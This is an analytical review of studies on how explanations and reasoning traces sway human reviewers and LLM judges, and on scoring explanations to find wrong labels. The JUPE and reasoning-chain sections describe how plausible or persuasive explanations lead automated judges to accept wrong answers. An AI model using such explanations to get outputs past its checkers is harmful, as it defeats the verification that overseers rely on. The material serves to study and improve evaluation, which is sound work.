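Palod and colleagues' data don't support their conclusion that only two-sided explanations helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, while the other kinds persuaded people whether or not the answer was right. People who saw the reasoning trace accepted many more right answers than people who saw a bare answer, and no more wrong ones. Their overall accuracy was 60.4%, the same as the two-sided group's. With every kind of explanation, people distinguished right answers from wrong ones slightly better than with a bare answer. But each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, which leaves a margin of roughly ten points either way on each rate, so the experiment can't rank the different kinds of explanation.

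The negative values for Kim and colleagues mean that people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. This happened because the study used questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot had answered correctly. Adding an explanation raised acceptance of right answers by 11 points and of wrong ones by about 5. People therefore got somewhat better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but they still accepted more than four in five of the wrong answers.

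An explanation may add nothing for readers who can check the answer themselves. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) had 19 undergraduates judge answers to competition mathematics problems. The students were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the model's working. The difference is about four judgments out of 152, which is too small to show that the working did harm, but there is no sign that it helped.

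### Length, fluency and the answer on the screen

Researchers have proposed several reasons why explanations make people more accepting, and have tested some of them much better than others.

Length is the best-tested feature of an explanation. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked people to estimate the probability that a model's answer was correct. The accompanying text ranged from a bare statement, such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]", to an explanation of around a hundred words. People gave higher probabilities when the explanation was longer, but they did not get better at ranking right answers above wrong ones. The average AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the bare statement. Both figures are low partly because the researchers assigned the expressions of certainty without regard to the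 model's actual confidence.

In a separate part of the study, people who read the models' ordinary explanations distinguished correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC of about 0.6, while the models' internal probabilities for their answers reached 0.75 to 0.78. The probabilities therefore contained information about which answers were likely to be wrong that was missing from the explanations. When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the responses whose wording matched the model's internal confidence, people got better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, which are all old now, but the length effect concerns the readers at least as much as the models.

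Fluency is a popular explanation, but it has much less evidence. Kim et al. and Palod et al. both suggest that people take smooth, expert-sounding prose as a sign of knowledge. This is plausible, but neither experiment varied the fluency while keeping the content fixed. Zhu et al. suspect that training models on human preferences makes their wrong explanations more convincing, but their evidence comes from models acting as raters, not people.

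Palod and colleagues do have a revealing result on explanations that people liked. When participants rated a reasoning trace as helpful, they accepted the answer 87% of the time, and when they rated it as unhelpful, 36% of the time. The reported figures imply that the answer was actually right in about 55% of the first cases and 44% of the second. Finding the trace helpful was thus a weak sign of a correct answer, and people treated it as a strong one. (They gave the rating after judging the answer, so some may have called a trace helpful because they had already decided to accept.)

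Another possibility is that people are swayed mostly by the answer itself, because once they have seen it, they find it hard to think of another. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) tested this with 410 annotators on subjective labelling tasks. It reports that annotators adopted the model's suggested labels so often that the overall mix of labels moved towards the model's. They were more confident than annotators working without suggestions, but no faster. When the researchers used the assisted labels as the ground truth for scoring models, the scores rose sharply, for some labels by more than half the full scale. A company that lets people approve a model's labels and then scores the model against those labels will get an inflated score.

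Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, measured the effects of an AI's answer and its explanation separately by showing them one at a time. The 27 participants first solved visual pattern puzzles, then saw the AI's answer, and then saw either written reasons or a heatmap of the parts of the image that had influenced the model. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the answer, and was 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence barely changed after the answer and rose only after the explanation.

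These effects matter for a common way of organising annotation. *Human-LLM Collaborative Annotation Through Effective Verification of LLM Labels* (Wang, Kim and colleagues, 2024) describes a procedure in which a model labels texts and explains each label, a second model scores the results, and people redo the labels with the lowest scores. In its summary of the work, the research lab Megagon Labs expects the explanations to help annotators "understand and trust" the model. Encouraging trust at that stage seems strange, because the labels that reach people are the ones most likely to be wrong. If half of those labels were wrong and annotators accepted answers at the rates found by Irons and colleagues, 38% of the labels they accepted would be wrong when they saw explanations, compared with 22% when they saw the full source text.

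### Contradictions and cheaper checks

Defenders of explanations can reply that an explanation, unlike a bare answer, gives the reader something to check. Good evidence supports this, at least when the mistake is visible in the text.

In the study by Si and colleagues, when people who saw only an explanation correctly overruled ChatGPT, their most common reason, given in 41% of cases, was that ChatGPT had contradicted itself. For example, ChatGPT called it false that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, but then wrote that he had died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in the Bronx. A reader can spot this contradiction without knowing anything about Hughes.

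Kim and colleagues found similar contradictions in three of their twelve explanations for wrong answers, and in none of those for right answers. One answer was that more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, followed by populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People answered correctly 30.3% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 16.7% when it didn't. The researchers had not planted the contradictions, so those three questions may have differed in other ways. What strikes me as more important for anyone relying on human readers is

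## Automated judges shown an answer with its explanation

Few companies can have people read every explanation, so many use a second language model instead. This automated judge receives the question, the answer and often the explanation, and decides whether the answer is correct. It is cheap to run and isn't subject to fatigue, but explanations may affect it much as they affect people. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, explanations made people much more willing to accept both right and wrong answers, but barely changed how well they could tell them apart.

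### The JUPE benchmark

*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models as judges of answers to questions about images. The main part of its benchmark, JUPE (Judge Under Plausible Explanation), has 180 questions about medical images, charts, and pictures that tend to make models invent details. GPT-5.4 mini answered 84 correctly and 96 incorrectly. The judges saw the image, the question and GPT-5.4 mini's answer, but not the correct one. They rated each answer "definitely incorrect", "probably incorrect", "probably correct" or "definitely correct", and Cai and colleagues counted the first two as rejections.

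Each judge assessed the same answer several times, with different explanations or none. GPT-5.4 mini also wrote the explanations, mostly in 80 to 100 words. One kind was the reasoning trace it produced with its answer. Another was a plain justification it wrote for a given answer without seeing the trace. One chart question asked which country ended with the second-lowest GDP per capita. The justification for "Ethiopia" was that Pakistan's line finishes at the bottom and Ethiopia's just above it, which a judge could check against the chart.

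One control was an empty explanation, made up of phrases about "key visual elements" that would suit any image. The other was a mismatched explanation, a reasoning trace for a different question. The next table gives the average rejection rates and the likelihood ratios calculated from them.

| Shown with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected | Ratio for "accept" | Ratio for "reject" |
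|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 42.4% | 23.3% | 1.33 | 0.55 |
| plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% | 1.24 | 0.42 |
| reasoning trace | 28.6% | 11.7% | 1.24 | 0.41 |
| persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% | 1.25 | 0.42 |
| empty explanation | 45.5% | 25.1% | 1.37 | 0.55 |
| mismatched explanation | 74.5% | 54.0% | 1.80 | 0.72 |

Cai and colleagues call the drop in rejections "plausibility capture". The average criterion moved toward acceptance by 0.39 with a plain justification and 0.45 with a reasoning trace. Average discriminability (d') rose by 0.04 and 0.09 respectively, but the confidence intervals run from roughly -0.2 to +0.3, so the explanations may have raised or lowered it somewhat.

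Even when a judge had called a wrong answer "definitely incorrect", it accepted the same answer 36% to 39% of the time when it came with a plausible explanation, compared with 10% of the time with the empty explanation.

The controls suggest that the judges responded to the support an explanation gave the answer, since text with no content made them slightly stricter. When shown a mismatched explanation, they rejected more than half of the correct answers, although the image and the answer had not changed. Cai and colleagues had GPT-5.4 mini rewrite its reasoning using 41 persuasion techniques, including flattery and threats, but on average these had about the same effect as a plain justification. Techniques with more persuasive rhetoric were no more effective than the others.

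### What the judges' verdicts are worth

Showing a judge the explanation makes its acceptance slightly weaker evidence that an answer is correct, and its rejection stronger evidence that an answer is wrong. We should expect this from a more lenient judge, because the few answers it rejects tend to be more clearly wrong.

Suppose a table has 1,000 values, 900 of them correct, and the average rates from JUPE apply. Without explanations, the judge rejects 252 values, of which 42 are wrong. With plain justifications, it rejects 143, of which 30 are wrong. If people recheck everything the judge rejects, the explanations spare them 109 checks, but they miss about 13 more errors. Those 109 checks would have found one error for every nearly nine values, only a little better than the one in about twelve they would find by checking accepted values at random. With or without explanations, about 92%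 of the values the judge accepts are correct, only slightly above the 90% in the whole table.

Accuracy is a poor guide to whether to show a judge the explanation. In JUPE, where about half the answers are wrong, the judges' average accuracy fell only from 58.3% to between 56.4% and 56.7% when they saw explanations, because accepting more correct answers nearly made up for accepting more wrong ones. In the table with 900 correct values, accuracy would rise from 73% to 82%, so a company that compared the two set-ups by accuracy would choose the one that misses more errors. A judge that accepted every value would score higher than either, at 90%.

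These ratios describe a judge picked at random from the fourteen for each answer, but no company picks judges that way. With plain justifications, the ratio for "accept" was about 2.8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 1.05 for Qwen3-VL-2B, a small open model whose acceptance is almost no evidence that an answer is correct. The figures for individual judges are also noisy. Gemini 3 Flash rejected six of the 84 correct answers when shown a plain justification and three when shown a reasoning trace, and that difference of three answers accounts for most of the gap between its two ratios for "reject", 0.22 and 0.12.

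The main questions were also hard for the judges, who answered only 52% correctly themselves. Cai and colleagues ran 12 of the judges on a second set of 120 questions about objects in everyday scenes, each paired with one correct and one wrong answer. Without explanations, the judges rejected 73.0% of the wrong answers and 13.7% of the correct ones. With plain justifications, they rejected 57.5% and 4.0%. The criterion shifted again, but the ratio for "reject" fell from 0.19 to 0.07, which makes a rejection strong evidence of an error. At these rates, a judge shown justifications would reject about 94 of the 1,000 values in the example, 58 of them actual errors. Without explanations, it would find 73 errors, but people would have to recheck 196 values. Someone with little time to recheck values might reasonably prefer the shorter list.

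### Two exceptions, and some easy questions

Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna rejected more wrong answers when they saw explanations. With plain justifications, Pro rejected 65 of the 96 wrong answers, up from 59, and Luna rejected 37, up from 27. Luna also rejected fewer correct answers, so it discriminated better between correct and wrong answers.

It isn't clear that either Pro or Luna made good use of the explanations. Pro's criterion moved by about the same small amount with the empty explanation as with the plausible ones, which suggests that their content had little effect. Luna's discriminability rose by 0.50 with a plain justification and 0.22 with a reasoning trace, but it also rose by 0.29 with the empty explanation. On the everyday scenes, Luna became more lenient, like most of the other judges, and rejected 70.8% of wrong answers, down from 75.0%. General ability doesn't explain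 the exceptions well, because Luna answered fewer of the main questions correctly than GPT-5.4, which did become more lenient.

Cai and colleagues tested whether the judges were swayed only because they didn't know the answers. They took 70 easy questions, had GPT-5.4 mini invent a plausible wrong answer to each, and added persuasive arguments for it. The judges got 93.2% of the questions right when answering for themselves. When judging, they rejected 84% of the wrong answers without an explanation and about 77% with one. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered every question correctly, but its rejection rate still fell by about six points when shown an explanation.

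The effect is smaller than on the hard questions, so knowing the answer probably helps. But I find the 84% more surprising than the drop. The judges accepted about one in six wrong answers to questions they could nearly always answer, before anyone had tried to persuade them. Being able to produce the right answer evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will use it when it checks someone else's. (This set has no correct answers, so it can't show whether discriminability changed.)

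### Telling the judge to be careful

One possible remedy is to warn the judge. Cai and colleagues tried five one-sentence instructions on ten of the judges, using persuasive arguments as the explanations.

| Condition | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| no explanation | 40.2% | 22.5% |
| explanation, no extra instruction | 24.4% | 11.3% |
| "be conservative" about accepting | 30.4% | 14.3% |
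| work out your own answer first | 27.5% | 13.3% |
| the explanation may bias you | 25.3% | 11.7% |
| the explanation may be persuasive | 25.2% | 11.2% |
| summarize the explanation first | 24.2% | 11.8% |

The first two instructions helped most. They increased the rejection of wrong answers by six and three percentage points, which Cai and colleagues report as relative gains of 25% and 13%. Cai and colleagues also report that the judges accepted more correct answers than they did without explanations, but that gain came from the explanations, and both instructions reduced it.

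Most of the average gain from the instruction to "be conservative" came from two models. Gemma 3-12B rejected 48.5% of wrong answers, up from 25.8%, and Gemma 3-4B rejected 58.2%, up from 36.6%, but their rejection rates for correct answers also rose by about 15 points each. The other eight judges gained two points on average. The instruction mainly made two judges stricter, which may be worth doing but doesn't make them better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

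When asked to solve the question first, Gemini 3 Flash rejected 37.4% of wrong answers instead of 30.8%, and it rejected hardly any more correct ones. The instruction made little difference for most other judges. Asking for a summary nearly doubled the share of wrong answers that Qwen3-VL-8B rejected, but cut the share for Gemma 3-12B by ten percentage points. The average in the table doesn't show either change. Because the effects vary so much between judges, an instruction is worth testing on the intended judge before use.

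### Long reasoning chains

Judges of text show larger and less regular effects. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) gave judges short answers to factual and mathematical questions, with or without the long reasoning chain that led to each answer. The judges had to reply "certain" if they were sure the answer was correct and "uncertain" otherwise, without reasoning first.

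The paper reports wrongly accepted answers as a share of all answers. The next table converts its figures for 500 factual questions into acceptance rates. Each cell gives the rate for the answer alone, then the rate for the answer with its reasoning.

| Answers from | Judge | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B | 84%, 96% | 50%, 86% | 1.0, 0.6 |
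| Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 91%, 75% | 45%, 23% | 1.5, 1.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91%, 56% | 29%, 8% | 1.9, 1.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-4o | 94%, 97% | 17%, 87% | 2.5, 0.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 92%, 78% | 12%, 63% | 2.6, 0.4 |

Tu and colleagues conclude that reasoning misleads weak judges, while strong ones can partly use it as evidence. On answers from Qwen3-8B, Claude's verdicts matched the ground truth 84% of the time when it saw the reasoning, up from 76%. But 77% of those answers were wrong, so any judge would have scored better by becoming stricter. Neither Claude nor DeepSeek improved in d', which measures how well a judge separates correct answers from wrong ones. Claude's stricter criterion did make its acceptance much stronger evidence that an answer was correct. With the reasoning, it accepted correct answers at 7.4 times the rate of wrong ones,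 up from 3.2 times, but it also rejected nearly half of the correct answers.

The results were more worrying for answers from DeepSeek-V3.1, which GPT-4o and Claude judged well without the reasoning and very badly with it. With the reasoning, the judges lost most of their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, so this was more than a shift in criterion. Tu and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek's reasoning looks sound even when the answer is wrong, but they didn't measure how plausible the two answering models' reasoning was, so their explanation for the difference is still a guess.

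The accuracy problem from the example above occurred in practice on grade-school mathematics. Qwen3-8B answered 470 of 500 problems correctly, then judged its own answers in a separate step. With only the answers, its verdicts were 75.2% accurate, and it accepted 12 of the 30 wrong answers. With the reasoning as well, its verdicts were 94.6% accurate, but it accepted 26 of the 30.

Tu and colleagues also kept the answer the same but added four true but irrelevant sentences to the start of the reasoning, such as one about how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun. GPT-4o's acceptance rate on factual questions fell from 48.6% to 18.4%, and DeepSeek's from 24.4% to 1.0%. Putting the same sentences at the end had less effect on GPT-4o. Tu and colleagues present this as a test of fluency, but the added sentences are fluent and only out of place, so the test seems closer to the mismatched explanations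 in JUPE.

### Explanations of the judges' own verdicts

Automated judges often explain their verdicts, and a company might read those explanations to decide which verdicts to trust. In *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems of Large Language Models*, Biskupski and Kleber (2026) audited three judges' explanations, which mostly concerned whether a chatbot's response was harmful or otherwise undesirable. They rated up to 98% of the explanations from GPT-4o and QwQ as high quality, and 80% to 86% of those from the much smaller Qwen2.5 7B.

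The paper concludes that the quality of explanations correlates with the correctness of verdicts. The better judges did write better explanations, but a reader would also need to know how often correct and wrong verdicts came with good ones, which the paper doesn't report. By a rough calculation, at least half of GPT-4o's wrong verdicts may have come with a good explanation. Its best F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) was 0.96, which would mean that about 4% of its verdicts were wrong. If only 2% of its explanations were poor, they could account for at most half of those wrong verdicts. The audit covered only a subset of the responses, so the true share could be different.

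The ratings may also depend partly on the verdicts. Biskupski and Kleber attribute the few poor explanations from the two stronger judges to those judges interpreting the task differently from the human annotator. An explanation may therefore have scored badly because its verdict disagreed with the annotator's, and the correlation would then partly result from how the explanations were rated.

*PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for judges, comes closer to providing the missing figure. Annotators read judges' explanations of wrong verdicts and tried to infer each verdict. They inferred the judge's wrong verdict from 87% of the explanations and the correct one from 2%. The wrong verdicts therefore usually followed from the reasons given for them, as did most of the wrong answers in Akimitsu's experiment. Explanations of wrong verdicts covered less of the reasoning that humans had given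 for the same item, but a checker can use this difference only if a human has already worked through the item.

Biskupski and Kleber also tested whether a model can find its mistakes by rereading its own verdict and explanation. Nearly every combination of model and prompt did worse after this second look. GPT-4o's average F1 score fell by only 0.01, and the largest drops were in small models.

A model that agrees with itself may still be unreliable. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) asked ten models to write answers with sound or deliberately flawed reasons and then to judge those answers. They mention filtering generated labels as one use of such self-checks. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models averaged 0.66 for right answers with right reasons and 0.58 for right answers with wrong reasons. A low score could mean that the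 model failed to notice a flaw or failed to write one. In a separate medical test, the models that were more consistent across a wider set of such tasks repeated more of the mistakes that physicians had identified. With only ten models, this is weak evidence that consistency causes the mistakes, but it is a good reason not to choose a checker for its consistency alone.

### From images to table cells

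Neither JUPE nor the experiments by Tu and colleagues used table cells, matched records or facts extracted from documents. The shift toward acceptance seems likely to occur with these data too, since it appeared with most judges on medical images, charts and everyday scenes, and in many of the tests with text. Its size is much harder to predict. On the chart questions, which are the closest to structured data, the share of wrong answers that judges rejected fell from 43.8% to 35.6% when they saw a plain justification. But only 19 of the chart answers were wrong, so a single answer changes one judge's rate by about five points.

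Checking an extracted fact against its source document is similar to checking an answer against an image. If the first model filled in the value from memory, the judge can compare it only with its own memory. The same was true of the factual questions, where reasoning chains did the most damage. For a score like Amazon's 9.5 for innovation, the judge may have only the explanation to judge by.

The explanation's format could also matter. When Cai and colleagues merged the answer and explanation into a single response, six open models raised their ratings of wrong answers by 0.20 to 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.14 when the two were separate. A red box around the object named in the answer made judges accept more wrong answers than the justification alone. Highlighting the passage that supposedly supports an extracted value might have the same effect, although the passage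 can also make an error easier to see. Explanations in tables are often much shorter than those in JUPE, so they may be less persuasive.

Both experiments also limited how much the judges could reason. Cai and colleagues set reasoning to the lowest level each model offered, and Tu and colleagues asked for only a verdict. When the six open models reasoned briefly before judging images, explanations still raised their ratings of wrong answers by 0.10 to 0.12 on the four-label scale. A stronger model that reasons at length, or searches for evidence of its own, might be much harder to mislead. A company can test its own judge on cells with known answers, with and without the explanations.

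## Finding wrong labels by scoring the explanations for them

Testing an automated judge on known answers works best when each item has one right answer. In many labelling tasks, though, competent people choose different labels for the same text and can all defend their choices. A label that only one person chose may be a mistake or a good reading that the others missed. Researchers have tried to tell these apart by checking whether the explanation for a label is sound. People wrote and judged the explanations in VariErr, a 2024 dataset, while language models did both in EVADE, a 2025 method.

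Both use natural language inference, a task in which the labeller decides whether a passage makes a statement true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral). In one passage, a newspaper's price for preprints "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents", and the statement is that preprints can cost as much as $5. Neutral is a reasonable label because the passage gives only the lowest price. But someone who takes 5 or 6 cents as the typical price could choose contradiction.

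### Annotators who withdraw their own reasons

In *VARIERR NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024), four annotators labelled 500 items from a collection of items that earlier labellers had disagreed on. They could give an item more than one label, and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label, 1,933 in all. At least a month later, the same four people saw all the explanations for each item, without the writers' names, and marked whether each one made sense for its label. A label counts as an error if nobody who chose it still accepts the explanation they wrote for it.

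For the preprints, one annotator chose entailment, two chose neutral and one chose contradiction. All four later rejected the explanation for entailment ("5 dollars for a piece of newspaper") and accepted both explanations for neutral. The annotator who chose contradiction withdrew that label, so it counts as an error, even though two of the other three found its explanation sensible.

By this standard, 129 of the 878 labels in the dataset (14.7%) were errors. If the majority of the other annotators had decided instead, 236 labels (27%) would have counted as errors. Annotators could see when the other three had all chosen a different label, and some may have abandoned their own for that reason.

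The definition also makes a label less likely to count as an error when more annotators chose it. Annotators failed to reaffirm 11% of their own explanations. If these failures were independent, a label chosen by one annotator would count as an error 11% of the time, but a label chosen by two would count as an error only about 1% of the time, because both would have to fail to reaffirm their explanations.

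Weber-Genzel and colleagues then tested ways of finding the errors without asking the annotators. Each method ranks the 878 labels from most to least suspicious. Average precision scores a ranking by taking the share of errors among the labels down to and including each error, then averaging those shares. A random order scores about 14.7%.

| Ranking based on | Average precision | Errors in the first 100 labels |
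|---|---|---|
| chance | 14.7% | 15 |
| GPT-3.5's scores for the explanations | 17.6% | 21 |
| training dynamics | 22.8% | 24 |
| GPT-4's scores for the explanations | 31.3% | 46 |
| how many annotators chose the label | 40.8% | 42 |
| the other annotators' verdicts | 46.5% | 47 |

The training-dynamics method trains a small classifier on the labels, without the explanations, and treats the labels the classifier is slow to learn as suspicious. GPT-4 read the explanations and ranked the labels, and its first 100 contained almost as many errors as the first 100 in the ranking by the other annotators' verdicts. GPT-3.5 read the same explanations and did much worse, so good explanations aren't enough on their own.

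Because simple counting worked well, it is hard to credit the explanations for GPT-4's result. GPT-4's prompt listed every explanation for the item, so it also showed how many people had chosen each label. Weber-Genzel and colleagues didn't run GPT-4 on the labels alone, so the benefit of the explanations is unknown. The best ranking, at 50.4%, used the count, broke ties with training dynamics, and didn't require reading any explanations.

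### A reason for every label

The two rounds took each annotator about 41 hours. To save that labour, Zuo, Plank and Peng (*EVADE*, 2025) used language models for both steps: Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, and Qwen2.5 7B and 72B. These open models are now well behind the best. For each item and each of the three labels, the model had to list every distinct explanation for why the label was right. It could write nothing if it judged the label false.

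The models almost never took that option. Qwen2.5 7B justified an average of 2.87 labels per item and the other three models justified 3.00, while the annotators had justified 1.76. Part of this gap comes from the instructions, because the annotators explained only the labels they had chosen and might have found reasons for the others if asked.

Still, the fact that a model gives an explanation is almost no evidence here that the label is right. There are 1,500 possible labels for the 500 items, and annotators stood by 749 of them. Qwen2.5 7B declined to justify about 65 of the 1,500. Even if it never declined a label that annotators stood by, the likelihood ratio would be only about 1.1. For the other three models it is 1.

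Instead of an explanation, Llama 3.3 70B occasionally wrote a note that the context didn't support the statement. Zuo and colleagues removed 17 of these notes because they explained nothing. The notes were probably better evidence of a wrong label than anything else from this step, but keeping them would have changed little because there were only 17 among some 4,000 explanations.

### Stricter scores and better rankings

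In the second step, each model gave its own explanations a validity score from 0 to 1 for how well they supported their labels. Zuo and colleagues tried three settings, in which the model saw one explanation at a time, all its own explanations for the item together, or the explanations from all four models (about 42 per item). The next table shows the average validity score in each setting and the average precision of the resulting error ranking.

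| Model | One at a time | With its own rivals | With all models' rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80, 15.3% | 0.50, 13.9% | 0.52, 13.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.85, 18.4% | 0.65, 22.6% | 0.64, 26.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.71, 16.4% | 0.57, 13.6% | 0.38, 14.5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.83, 18.8% | 0.73, 16.7% | 0.70, 18.8% |

All four models gave lower scores when they were also given rival explanations. Zuo and colleagues suggest that a model scoring one explanation at a time is overconfident because it isn't given the case for the other labels. That is plausible, but a lower average shows only that the scoring became stricter. The rankings show how well a model separates errors from other labels, and only Llama 3.3 70B clearly improved on that. Llama 3.1 8B lowered its scores more than Llama 3.3 70B in both settings, but its ranking fell slightly below chance.

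Qwen2.5 7B shows the same problem in another way. When it scored explanations alongside all their rivals and Zuo and colleagues discarded the low-scoring ones, 1.49 labels per item remained, close to the annotators' 1.50. But its ranking of likely errors was no better than chance, so the filtering removed about the right number of labels without singling out the wrong ones.

In its best setting, Llama 3.3 70B placed 31 of the 129 errors among the 100 labels it ranked most suspicious, compared with 24 for training dynamics and about 15 for a random order. The other 778 labels were 87.4% correct, compared with 85.3% for the whole dataset. The lead of seven errors over training dynamics could easily be luck, especially since this was the best of twelve settings.

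The other annotators' verdicts scored 46.5% and the best model scored 26.8%, so the rankings don't support Zuo and colleagues' conclusion that language models often detect errors about as well as human annotators. GPT-4 had already scored 31.3% on the same data.

One likely reason for the weak results is that the models didn't score the explanations that the annotators had withdrawn. An annotator may drop a label because the explanation was careless, and a model may write a better explanation for the same label and score it highly. The model may be right to do so, but this counts as a failure in the ranking. EVADE also has no condition in which the model scores the label without an explanation, so it can't show that writing explanations improved the ranking.

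Newer models may do better, though evidence from a related task is not encouraging. In *On the Limits of Scale* (2026), people and models judged whether failures by vision-language models, which answer questions about images, were genuine errors or the result of a bad or ambiguous annotation. Three people reviewed 127 questions and, by majority vote, attributed 20 of the failures to the annotation. Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with the majority on 84.3% of the questions, the same rate as a judge that called every failure a genuine error would have achieved, and GPT-5.4 agreed on 88.2%.

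Another way to score explanations is to train a classifier on labels that people have already checked. Ahtisham and colleagues did this with the reasons language models gave for labelling teachers' remarks. Their classifier detected mistakes by GPT-5 and o3 (F1 above 0.85) more reliably than mistakes by Claude 4.5 Sonnet (F1 of 0.75). The researchers suspect that when more fluent models are wrong, their explanations look more like correct ones.

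They also trained a separate classifier for each label. Such a classifier can't improve its predictions by inferring from the wording which label the model chose. The F1 scores ranged from 0.86 for remarks that press pupils for accuracy to 0.46 for remarks that ask pupils to respond to each other's ideas. Even 0.86 may not be impressive, because a classifier that calls every label in a group correct gets the same score if 75% of them are correct.

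### Training on the labels that remain

Zuo and colleagues also tested whether removing suspicious labels improves a classifier trained on the data. They took two small language models, BERT and RoBERTa, that had already been trained on the task with a much larger dataset, and trained them further on different versions of the labels for the 500 items. They then tested the models on 550 other items, each labelled by 100 crowdworkers. A higher F1 score is better, as is a lower Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far a model's predicted probabilities are from the distribution of the crowd's labels.

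| Labels used for training | BERT F1 | BERT divergence | RoBERTa F1 | RoBERTa divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all three labels for every item | 0.450 | 0.118 | 0.331 | 0.119 |
| annotators' labels | 0.584 | 0.170 | 0.625 | 0.167 |
| annotators' labels, without those they withdrew | 0.550 | 0.251 | 0.613 | 0.247 |
| annotators' labels, without those Llama 3.3 70B rejected | 0.610 | 0.192 | 0.676 | 0.181 |
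| only the labels Llama 3.3 70B accepted | 0.621 | 0.072 | 0.635 | 0.082 |

The last two rows use the scores that Llama 3.3 70B gave when it saw all the rivals. Removing the annotators' labels that a model had rejected raised F1 by 0.002 to 0.057 in all 24 combinations of scoring model, setting and classifier, but made the divergence worse in 23 of them. Training on a model's accepted labels alone beat training on the annotators' labels on F1 in only seven of 24 combinations.

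The first row shows that the divergence measures little here. Three of the models justified every label, so before any scoring, every item had the same training target of one third for each label. These targets contain no information about the items, but training on them produced a lower divergence than training on the annotators' careful labels. The crowdworkers' items come from the same collection, selected for disagreement, so a classifier that spreads its probability across the labels gets a low divergence. Removing labels makes the classifier more confident, which tends to raise the divergence whether or not the labels were wrong.

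That could also explain why removing the labels that annotators had withdrawn increased the divergence, but not why it also lowered F1. Perhaps many crowdworkers would have chosen the withdrawn labels, in which case they were errors only by the standards of the annotators who withdrew them. Whatever the reason, the result makes it hard to treat these labels as errors while judging corrections by the classifier's performance.

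The gains in F1 don't show that the models found errors either. BERT's highest F1 on pruned labels, 0.642, came from removing the labels that Qwen2.5 7B rejected after seeing all the rivals, and its scores in that setting ranked errors no better than chance. Removing the same number of labels at random would have been a useful comparison. The gain in F1 may be enough for someone who only wants a better classifier, but making a list of wrong labels to correct requires a good ranking.

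### Judges as noisy instruments

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, treat labelling as survey researchers treat answers to a questionnaire, as a measurement with several sources of error. In their basic model, the label that annotator i gives item j on occasion t depends on

μ_j + β_j + ρ_i + σ_ijt

Here μ is the true label, β is the difficulty of the item, ρ is the annotator's lasting tendencies, and σ is temporary lapses, such as those caused by tiredness. For tasks with several defensible labels, the sum also includes a term δ_ij for how annotator i reads item j. A logistic regression turns the sum into a probability.

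They applied a version of this to the second round of VariErr, to predict whether judge k would accept the explanation that annotator i had written for item j:

log odds of acceptance = α + annotator_i + judge_k + item_j + pair_ik

The last term allows for pairs of people who agree with each other unusually often or rarely. The standard deviations were 1.08 for judges, 0.97 for items, 0.48 for pairs and 0.13 for the annotators who wrote the explanations. In the average case, a judge accepts an explanation about 91% of the time. A judge one standard deviation stricter would accept it 76% of the time, and a judge one standard deviation more lenient would accept it 97% of the time. Varying the annotator by one standard deviation in either direction gives acceptance rates of 89% and 92%. Verdicts therefore depended much more on who judged the explanation than on who wrote it, although four judges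 are too few to estimate precisely how much judges vary.

The model has no term for the quality of a particular explanation, which is what a checker most wants to know. An item with one bad label and two good ones gets a single item effect for all three. The pair effect is also hard to interpret, because the 16 pairs include annotators judging their own work, which they may do more generously.

A second regression predicts when annotators reject their own explanations, and VariErr bases its definition of an error on these rejections. An average annotator rejects about 7% of their own explanations, one who is a standard deviation more self-critical rejects 21%, and one who is a standard deviation less self-critical rejects 2%. The item being labeled has almost no effect on the rejection rate. Some of the 129 errors therefore probably reflect a self-critical annotator more than a bad label,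 and some bad labels were probably missed because their annotators were less self-critical. Even an ideal method could not rank these errors perfectly without knowing who wrote each explanation.

Chew and colleagues also compare ambiguous items with the rest. A label on an otherwise average item has about a 6% chance of differing from the consensus if the item is unambiguous, and about a 35% chance if it is ambiguous. But ambiguity lowers the odds that authors reject their own explanations by about a third. Chew and colleagues infer that people find their own readings of ambiguous items coherent even when others disagree. Both results follow partly from the definition of ambiguity, because an item counts as ambiguous if annotators judged more than one of its labels valid. Anyone who chose the less popular of two valid labels then differs from the consensus, and an author who still judges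 their own unusual label valid helps to make the item ambiguous.

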